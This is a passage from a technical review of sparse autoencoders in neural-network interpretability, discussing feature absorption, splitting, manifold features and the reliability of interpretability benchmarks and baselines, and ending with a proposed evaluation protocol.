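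If dogs make up a share $r$ of the animal inputs, the mean L1 on those inputs is $1+r$ for the true dictionary and $1+0.414r$ for the merged one. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower L1 however rare dogs are. In the earlier example of two features that sometimes occur together, the wrong axes had the lower L1 only if the features occurred together often enough, because each also occurred alone. Here the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature, so no input has a lower L1 with the original dog atom than with the merged one.

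No dictionary of any width can beat the merged one. With atoms of length 1, the L1 norm of an exact code is never smaller than the length of the activation, and the merged dictionary reaches that limit on every input. Training has no barrier to cross either. If the dog atom tilts gradually from $d$ towards $a$, in the direction $d+\delta a$, a dog input costs

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.414 at $\delta=1$. A run that starts at the true dictionary will therefore leave it, and separate runs can agree perfectly on the merged one.

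L0 doesn't help identify the true dictionary, because the merged atom lowers it from 2 to 1 on dog inputs. A TopK rule with $k=1$ reconstructs dog inputs exactly only if the dictionary contains the merged atom. The merged atom would also count as a match for "dog" at the usual threshold of 0.7.

In the merged dictionary, the animal entry is zero on every dog. An analyst who looks at that entry's strongest activations sees cats, horses and cows, and will probably label it "animal", when it actually means "animal other than a dog".

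### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption and showed it in a small simulation. They placed four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four atoms and an L1 penalty. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the second feature's atom became the sum of the two feature directions, and the first feature's atom was inactive whenever the second feature was present.

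They also prove that an ordinary one-pass encoder can compute such a code. In the notation above, the encoder gets the animal entry by taking the input's dot product with $a-\delta d$, which gives 1 for other animals and $1-\delta$ for dogs. The proof lets the merged atom grow longer as it absorbs more. As it does, the sparsity penalty on a dog input falls from 2 to 1, but part of that drop comes from the added length. Fixing the length at 1 gives the formula above, which also falls at every step, so the conclusion stands.

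Absorption can occur even when the second feature does not always imply the first. When the second feature occurred without the first feature in 5% of cases, the first feature's entry dropped from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both. In another variant, where the first feature varied slightly in size, its entry was 0.22 when both features had size 1 and 0 when the first feature's size fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call these cases partial absorption.

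They tested language models using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for the matching entries in published SAEs. One SAE had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", but another entry specific to that word was active. The "short" atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main atom's. But its entry was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

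Setting the "short" entry to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the S direction was removed from the atom beforehand. This is good evidence that the model uses the absorbed part and that the overlap between the two directions isn't an accident.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and smaller sets trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure counts a case only if the main entries are completely off and one other entry clearly dominates, so it probably misses many. But absorption is unusually likely with first letters, since every word implies its first letter and a common word can easily get its own entry. The measured rates may not carry over to other hierarchies.

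### Splitting and dictionary size

With more atoms, an SAE can divide a broad feature completely. If every animal input is a dog, a cat or a horse, and each species has its own merged atom, no input needs a separate atom for "animal". Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from Bricken and co-workers, in which a smaller SAE had one atom for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

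Splitting is often harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one entry for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase one. They detect such splits by training a classifier on the best $k$ entries and checking whether adding one more raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. An analyst who finds both entries can combine them into "starts with L". Absorption is harder to repair because the exceptions are spread across many specific entries that hardly look related to the broad feature.

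Even independent features can merge if the dictionary has spare atoms, which the dog example did not need. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six atoms can code a blue square with two active entries, one for "blue" and one for "square". Nine atoms can give each combination its own entry, so only one is active. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, this lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.414.

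They argue from such effects that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one, together with their code entries. Some atoms improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated existing atoms, though they could replace those atoms. On GPT-2, each of the four doublings in size from 768 to 12,288 atoms added both kinds. For example, the 1,536-atom SAE had an atom for the phrase "make sure", while the closest atom in the 768-atom SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

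A second SAE was trained on the atoms of the first to test whether they break down further. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 atoms as a combination of about four atoms from a new set of 2,304. The atom for Albert Einstein became a combination of atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the explanations of the parts picked the right original atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The new atoms also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on the activations.

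The missing information shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, which is unsurprising given how few atoms they had. The evidence that large SAEs learn composites is more interesting but less conclusive, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The network's representation of Einstein could also be close to those of scientists and Germans because the concepts are related, without being a sum of them. The experiments do show that an SAE's width changes the units an analyst sees, and Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several widths for a given task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

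### A condition that optimal features must meet

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains splitting and absorption without assuming how the data arose. Dorrell considers dictionaries with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and atoms of length 1, where every input can have its best possible code. At a local optimum, no small change can lower the loss to first order. This limits which features can appear together.

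For each feature $j$, let $u_j=z_j/\bar z_j-1$, where $\bar z_j$ is the average of $z_j$ over all inputs. This number is $-1$ when the feature is off and positive when it is more active than average. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between atoms $i$ and $j$, every feature $i$ at a local optimum must satisfy

$$-(\cos\theta_{i1},\dots,\cos\theta_{iN})\in\operatorname{conv}\{(u_1,\dots,u_N): z_i=0\}.$$

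The right-hand side is the convex hull, meaning all weighted averages, of the points $(u_1,\dots,u_N)$ that occur while feature $i$ is off.

Let "animal" be feature $i$. Whenever it is off, "dog" is off too, so $u_{\text{dog}}$ is always $-1$, and so is every weighted average of it. The condition then requires $-\cos\theta=-1$, so the two atoms must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain different atoms for "animal" and "dog". If dogs sometimes occurred without animals, $u_{\text{dog}}$ would also take positive values, and perpendicular atoms could meet the condition.

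This happens because adding a little of the animal direction to the dog atom allows a smaller animal entry on every dog input, with the same reconstruction. Only an input with the dog feature but not the animal feature could prevent this, because its animal entry is already zero and cannot go lower. After full absorption, the two entries are never both nonzero on the same input, and mutually exclusive features easily meet the condition. Absorption is then a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

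Leaving the narrower feature out of the dictionary also distorts the broad one. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom takes on part of the labrador direction, even if the two true directions are perpendicular. A feature that varies widely while the other atoms are off can be left out without distorting them.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated it on the training text, and no sampled group of up to 100 features did either. English Wikipedia also produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Applying the SAE to other layers produced violations too, with more at layers further from layer 8. Most violations were hierarchical. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was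 active so often that it was active whenever a feature for words like "as" was.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the features are right, since the absorbed dictionary passes and the true one fails. The pairwise test is also easy for rare features to pass. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, always with the same size, $u_j$ reaches 99, so the pair passes if the feature occurs even once while the other is off. The failures on new data are more useful, because they show that the SAE's units suit its training text and would not be optimal elsewhere.

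### One atom for every ray

Splitting continues as a dictionary gets wider, because whenever an activation uses two different atoms, a new atom pointing straight at the activation gives a lower L1 norm. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, each ray of data gets its own atom. With exact reconstruction, the rays start from the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. If no two activations lie on the same ray, the optimal dictionary is a lookup table with one atom per activation.

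With a sparsity penalty that tolerates some error, adding atoms stops helping sooner. If the loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the L1 norm, a new atom lowers it only when some activation has a reconstruction error with norm greater than $\lambda$. In a simulation, a dictionary with 30 atoms trained on points forming a cross used only four of them, one for each arm.

Language-model SAEs are far from this limit. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, the average number of active entries rose from 35 with 768 atoms to 44 with 98,304, whereas the limit would allow at most one. The extra atoms mostly improved reconstruction. Still, the limit means we cannot expect a plain sparse dictionary to stop splitting features once it is wide enough to contain every true one.

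The same theory explains why SAEs sometimes split a single feature into two opposite atoms. A quantity that is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs needs one atom. A quantity that varies on more than half needs two, one for values above the median and one for values below. Sun and co-workers had found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, as Dorrell notes, and eliminated them by allowing negative code entries.

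### Features that need more than one direction

The examples so far assume that each true feature is one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) used SAEs to search for features that cannot be split into separate one-dimensional ones under any choice of axes. It found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to compute answers, for example when adding a number of days to a weekday.

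Several dictionaries are equally valid for a feature that fills a circle evenly, as in the earlier example of an object's orientation, but the L1 penalty favours those with more atoms. With atoms evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the average L1 norm is about 1.27 for four atoms, 1.07 for seven and 1.02 for fourteen.

Even seven separate points, one for each day of the week, hardly determine the axes if there are only four atoms, because the average L1 norm stays between 1.268 and 1.276 at every orientation. With seven atoms, the best dictionary is unique. It has one atom per day and an L1 norm of exactly 1, but a list of seven atoms no longer shows that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

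Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the question to manifolds, smooth curves or surfaces along which a concept such as temperature, colour or age varies. In their terms, an SAE can either capture a manifold, using a small fixed group of atoms that spans all of it, or tile it, using different atoms for different regions. They prove that capture is possible if the dictionary already contains a suitable group and its mutual coherence is low enough. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a group.

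One study trained TopK SAEs on simulated mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. With fewer, they broke each manifold into pieces, and with more, they spread it over many redundant atoms, which the study calls dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of its most useful atoms. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold needs, so none of the types captured it compactly. On the manifold for years, many atoms responded to a particular last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training runs find different atoms because different sets of atoms can tile the same manifold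 equally well. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that runs with different seeds share subspaces.

Whether a given manifold is really continuous needs its own test. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they moved a layer-2 activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28, near the output, changed the behaviour more smoothly. This may be why Bhalla and colleagues, who worked at layer 19, saw smooth changes in the model's predictions as they moved from Wednesday to Thursday.

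If the circle represented continuous time, late Monday should lie closer to Tuesday than early Monday does. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the hour shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as changing the hour did. Moving an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, weekday names clustered around the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

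One atom per day may be a fair description of the model's states for weekdays. The evidence for this comes from the intervention and the web text rather than from sparsity, since seven atoms would have a lower L1 norm than four even if the states formed a continuous circle. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, so the result could differ for temperature or colour.

### Constraints that fit the structure

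One response to these problems is group sparsity, which puts several entries in a group and penalises the group's L2 norm instead of the sum of its absolute values. When two perpendicular atoms in one group code a circle, the penalty is 1 at every angle. A dictionary with an atom for every point has the same penalty, so splitting the circle into more atoms does not lower it. The axes within the plane remain arbitrary, but the analyst only needs to identify the plane.

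Hierarchies need a different penalty. One version adds the magnitude of the child's entry to the larger of the parent's and child's magnitudes, which gives $|z_{\text{dog}}|+\max(|z_{\text{animal}}|,|z_{\text{dog}}|)$ for the animal example. The table compares the penalty for a dog input when the second atom is the true direction and when it is the merged one.

| Penalty | True "dog" atom | Merged atom |
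|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group, both entries together | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Hierarchical, "dog" below "animal" | 2 | 2.83 |

The group penalty is the same for the true and merged atoms, and lower, at 1.22, for an atom halfway between them. The hierarchical penalty is lower for the true atom than for the merged one, and it is still 1 for other animals. But this works only if the merged atom has to sit below "animal". If the dictionary has a spare atom at the top level, that atom can take the merged direction with a penalty of 1.41, and absorption returns. The analyst therefore needs to know a good deal about the hierarchy in advance.

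Nested (Matryoshka) SAEs require less knowledge, because the analyst fixes only the sizes of the nested groups of atoms. Suppose the first group contains only the "animal" atom, which must reconstruct the activation alone. On a dog input, the true code then leaves $d$ unexplained, a squared error of 1. The absorbed code doesn't use the animal atom on dogs, so it leaves all of $a+d$ unexplained, an error of 2. Nesting thus discourages absorption, but it also biases the animal atom towards dogs. The single direction that best reconstructs all animal inputs tilts from $a$ towards $d$ by an angle $t$ with $\tan 2t=2r/(1-r)$, or about 6 degrees if 10% of the animals are dogs.

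The evidence for these alternatives is mixed. On SynthSAEBench, where most features belong to hierarchies, nested SAEs came first by one measure and last by another. They were also among the five types that failed to capture manifolds compactly on Llama. Chanin and colleagues mention group and hierarchical sparsity only as ideas for future work. Opposite pairs disappeared once entries could be negative, which is a clearer success, but that case was much simpler because the only structure involved was the sign.

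An analyst who doesn't know the structure in advance can fit an ordinary SAE and look for groups afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of entries tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other entries. It recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing the atoms' directions did not separate the known groups, because atoms that cover different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, since entries that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

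## Testing whether the recovered features are interpretable

If sparse axes are the right ones, people should find them easier to understand than arbitrary axes, and in most experiments they do. Klindt and colleagues treat a high interpretability score as a sign that sparse coding has found the true features. This inference holds only if wrong axes score lower, but several controls show that they can score about as high.

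### Rotating the neurons of vision networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions in the same layer, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each neuron, they looked at the held-out images that activated it most. For each random direction $v$, they looked at the held-out images with the largest $v\cdot x$, where $x$ is the layer's activations. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, so they concluded that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

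They judged this by eye, without a score, and their descriptions were loose. They labelled one neuron "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and one random direction "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Because both labels contain "or", each can fit a mixture of two features.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They collected images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron they highlighted the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active and compared the highlighted area $A$ with the area $C$ covered by each concept:

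$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

Rotating the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random orthogonal matrix produced axes that detected 80% fewer concepts, even though the rotation loses no information. Partial rotations gave intermediate results. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in a second network too. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did.

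The two groups reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the most extreme images and accepted any description. Images that a network represents similarly have similar projections onto every direction, so the top images for a random direction can easily have something in common. Bau and colleagues required a match with one concept from a fixed list across the whole dataset. Their result is better evidence that the neurons' axes are special. However, their score doesn't count concepts missing from the list, and some of the drop after rotation could come from several rotated axes detecting the same concept.

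However, the threshold is lenient. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, a neuron passes when about 19% of its highlighted area falls on that concept. A direction could therefore divide its highlights evenly among up to five such concepts and still pass. The test can detect a random rotation, which mixes 256 neurons, but may miss a mixture of two features.

Neurons can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable axes. Klindt and colleagues cite their own 2023 study of vision networks, in which linear combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than single neurons. A learned dictionary might therefore find directions that are more interpretable than the neurons.

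### Word intrusion

Researchers had already tested sparse axes on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The usual test is word intrusion, which Chang and co-workers introduced in 2009 for topic models. A rater sees a few words that score highly on a coordinate, shuffled with one word that scores low, and has to find the odd one out. In "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants", the intruder is "devote". If the coordinate has no clear meaning, the rater can only guess.

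Klindt and colleagues review two early results. In the 2012 experiment mentioned earlier, Murphy and co-workers compared dense coordinates from singular value decomposition with non-negative sparse embeddings. Precision was 46% for the dense coordinates and 92% for the sparse ones. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the advantage was specific to interpretability. In 2015, Faruqui and co-workers applied sparse coding to existing embeddings, and raters' accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, while agreement between raters rose from 70% to 77%.

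Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, ran a later comparison on FastText embeddings, with four high-scoring words and one intruder:

| Coordinates | Raters' accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense embeddings | 31% | 27–34% |
| Faruqui and co-workers' learned dictionary | 77% | 74–80% |
| Templeton's dictionary of existing words | 80% | 77–83% |
| The same, with each coordinate's word as a hint | 84% | 81–86% |

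Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Assuming raters guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it on about 14% of the dense coordinates and 71% of the learned dictionary's coordinates. The dense coordinates can fairly represent arbitrary axes because losses based on inner products don't determine how the embeddings are rotated.

But the learned dictionary scored about the same as one whose atoms were mostly ordinary words. Templeton built the word dictionary from 3,000 word vectors, chosen by a simple rule, and 11 other directions, mostly for grammatical properties such as "noun" or "past tense". The two dictionaries represent the same embeddings differently, so they cannot both be the true one. The word dictionary also lost a lot of information, which word intrusion doesn't measure. Accuracy on word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", fell from 88% with the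 original embeddings to 33% with their reconstructions.

The task also depends on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple, orange, android", where the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Raters also see only the words that activate a coordinate most strongly, so a coordinate can pass even if its weaker activations mean something else.

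### How automatic interpretation scores a feature

SAEs have too many features for people to rate by hand, so researchers use language models as raters. In 2023, Bills and co-workers at OpenAI introduced a method for single neurons in which one model is given text that activates the neuron and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of other text. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of automatic interpretation to SAEs.

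Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so later versions use simpler tasks. In "detection", the model reads several excerpts and picks those that contain a token on which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing is the more specific test. If a feature responds to the word "bank", a vague explanation such as "text about finance" might pass detection, but it would not help the model choose between "bank" and "loan" in the same sentence.

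SAE features usually score well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured average scores between 0.82 and 0.87 for published SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores come from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, which samples 1,000 features and measures how often the predictions match the features' actual behaviour.

An explanation can score well on a test and still be unreliable at identifying the feature's activations in ordinary text. An explanation that matches 90% of active examples and 10% of inactive ones scores 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. But if the feature is active on only 0.4% of tokens in ordinary text, it will be inactive on more than 96% of the tokens that the explanation matches there.

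### Plausible explanations from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it is a useful baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each model. One version had the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained word embeddings.

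In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest model scored lower relative to the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and co-workers that automatic interpretation could separate trained from random one-layer transformers. A fourth control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Its scores were near chance, so not every explanation passes the test.

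The examples suggest that random networks do so well because many of their features respond to a single token. One was active on "Stark" in the place name "Starkville", the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature is easy to predict once the explainer identifies the token, although here the explainer wrote a vague explanation about people and entities with authority.

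Random weights can also preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Multiplying the embeddings by a random matrix, like rotating them, changes the atoms but not the sparse code. A random network has nonlinear layers too, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that these could make activations look sparser than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Either way, an SAE trained on a random network may find real structure in its activations, but that structure is not evidence of anything the network learned.

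To separate the two cases, they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. It was generally lower in the random models, where features that responded to many tokens usually had poor explanations. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations.

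High entropy alone doesn't show that features are interpretable, because the noise control had the highest entropy and almost no accurate explanations. An analyst should look for features with both high entropy and high explanation scores. Comparing training runs also helps, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Are SAE benchmarks reliable?

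Chanin tested the benchmarks by damaging a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which had 16,000 atoms, in two known ways. One version had its atoms shuffled, so each code entry was paired with the wrong direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept about the same number of entries active. Concept detection and causal editing in the table are the tests that Korznikov and colleagues used to compare trained SAEs with frozen random ones.

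| SAE | Concept detection, five atoms | Automatic interpretation | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, atoms shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms necessarily left the automatic interpretation score unchanged, because the score depends only on when each code entry is active, and the encoder alone determines that. A high score is therefore evidence about the code but not about the dictionary's directions, which are the subject of many claims about a feature basis.

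Causal editing depends on the atoms, and its score fell sharply to 0.29 when they were shuffled. Doing nothing would score about 0.5, so editing with the shuffled atoms seems to have changed facts that should have stayed the same. Some of the drop may be due to bad reconstruction.

The random SAE's automatic interpretation score of 0.694 is also high for an encoder that has learned nothing. The trained SAE's score of 0.79 is therefore better read as a gain of about 0.1 from training than as evidence that 79% of the features are meaningful.

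Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the simulated activations of SynthSAEBench. Its atoms were the true directions of the 4,096 most common features, and its codes were exact. A good benchmark should rank it first, but one test, spurious correlation removal, ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. That test trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the code entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test removed 500 entries instead of the usual ten, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse (a rank correlation of $-0.64$).

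Concept detection was a better measure, with higher scores for SAEs whose atoms were closer to the true features. But scores were nearly perfect even when the dictionary was rather inaccurate. With 16 atoms, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between their atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The oracle couldn't be used to test automatic interpretation, since simulated features have no meaning for a language model to describe. So the most common proxy for true features has not had the most direct test of whether it tracks them.

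Automatic interpretation gives repeatable scores. Five runs on the same SAE with 65,000 atoms gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that a difference between two single runs should exceed 0.016 before anyone relies on it. But when Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures, not including automatic interpretation, could distinguish the variants with confidence.

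### Mixtures that are easy to interpret

Klindt and colleagues assume that true features score 1 for interpretability and mixtures score less. This is plausible for elephants and balls, but it fails for features that belong together. Let $f_1$ be 1 for words that start with a capital L, let $f_2$ be 1 for words that start with a lowercase l, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then $f_1+f_2$ is 1 for every word that starts with either. The description "words that start with L" predicts this mixture perfectly, so the mixture also scores 1.

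The difference $f_1-f_2$ is just as easy to describe: it is $1$ for a capital L, $-1$ for a lowercase one and $0$ for everything else. Apart from scale, the sum and difference are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the average score is 1 before and after the rotation. The L1 norm is lower on the original axes because no word starts with both a capital and a lowercase L, but interpretability gives no independent reason to choose them.

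Chanin uses a similar example to argue that human concepts need not correspond to single features. A network might have one feature for uppercase L and another for lowercase L, or one for the letter and another for its case. People understand both descriptions, so asking them which is clearer won't show which one the network uses.

Absorption is a more practical problem. In the earlier example, the "animal" entry is inactive on dogs, but an explainer would probably still label it "animals". Suppose half of the test examples activate the entry, half do not, and dogs appear in 1% of the inactive ones. The explanation is wrong about every dog, but it scores 99.5% if it makes no other mistakes.

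Both failures involve related features. A mixture of unrelated features is usually hard to describe, so testing for interpretability can expose it. Features that imply each other or often occur together are harder to separate using sparsity, and their mixtures are often easy to describe. The proxy is therefore least useful where sparsity is most likely to fail. Testing for interpretability can also lead us to reject a true feature if people have no concept for it, as in Elhage and colleagues' protein-folding example.

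A low interpretability score is informative when an analyst has reason to expect familiar concepts. If a model answers questions about cities and countries and none of its recovered features can be explained, the dictionary or the explainer has probably failed. A high score is weaker evidence that the dictionary is right, because many wrong dictionaries would also score highly.

### A protocol for testing interpretability

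An SAE needs a different rotation test from the one used on vision networks. Rotating the activations and retraining the SAE should leave the codes almost unchanged, because sparse coding is equivariant to rotation, so the test would show little difference. Rotating all the code entries together makes nearly every entry active on nearly every input, so almost any sparse code would look better by comparison.

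A more useful test is to rotate two entries at a time. The analyst replaces the entries $z_i$ and $z_j$ with

$$\frac{z_i+z_j}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z_i-z_j}{\sqrt2},$$

and has the explainer write new explanations for both. The pairs should include entries that often occur together and entries with similar explanations, as well as random pairs. If the mixtures of related entries score as well as the originals, interpretability gives no reason to prefer the original axes for those pairs. This also tests Klindt and colleagues' assumption on the actual model.

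Each of the other baselines checks a different explanation for a high score:

| Baseline | How to build it | What a clear gap supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE | Use random weights and match the number of active entries | SAE training made the code more interpretable |
| Frozen decoder | Train only the encoder and biases | Learning the atoms mattered |
| Untrained network | Randomise the network's weights, then train a new SAE | The network's training mattered |
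| Shuffled atoms | Pair each code entry with another entry's atom | The measure depends on the dictionary |

All versions should use the same text, explainer and scorer. The untrained network should be tested both with and without the trained word embeddings, to show how much of the score comes from the embeddings. Comparing features with similar token entropy also helps, so that many single-token features don't hide a smaller number of more abstract ones. Test examples should include near misses, such as dogs for an entry labelled "animals", and the report should give the false-alarm rate in ordinary text.

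Interpretability should be reported together with the share of training runs in which a feature reappears and the effect of changing it, because one result can improve while another gets worse. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features that often reappeared, the average interpretability score rose a little, but scores for targeted edits fell slightly. Averages over the whole dictionary also don't show whether the same features pass all three tests. If 80% of features are interpretable, 50% are reproducible and 50% have the predicted effect, there may be no feature that passes all three. Analysts should therefore report the results for each feature, at least for a random sample.

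For the causal test, the analyst should turn the explanation into a prediction before intervening. If an entry is thought to mean "the text is in French", adding its atom should make French words more likely, and adding a different atom of the same size should have much less effect. A feature that is interpretable and reproducible but fails this test may describe the text without playing the expected role in the network. A feature that is reproducible and has a consistent effect but no good explanation is worth keeping, since the network may be using something people haven't named yet.
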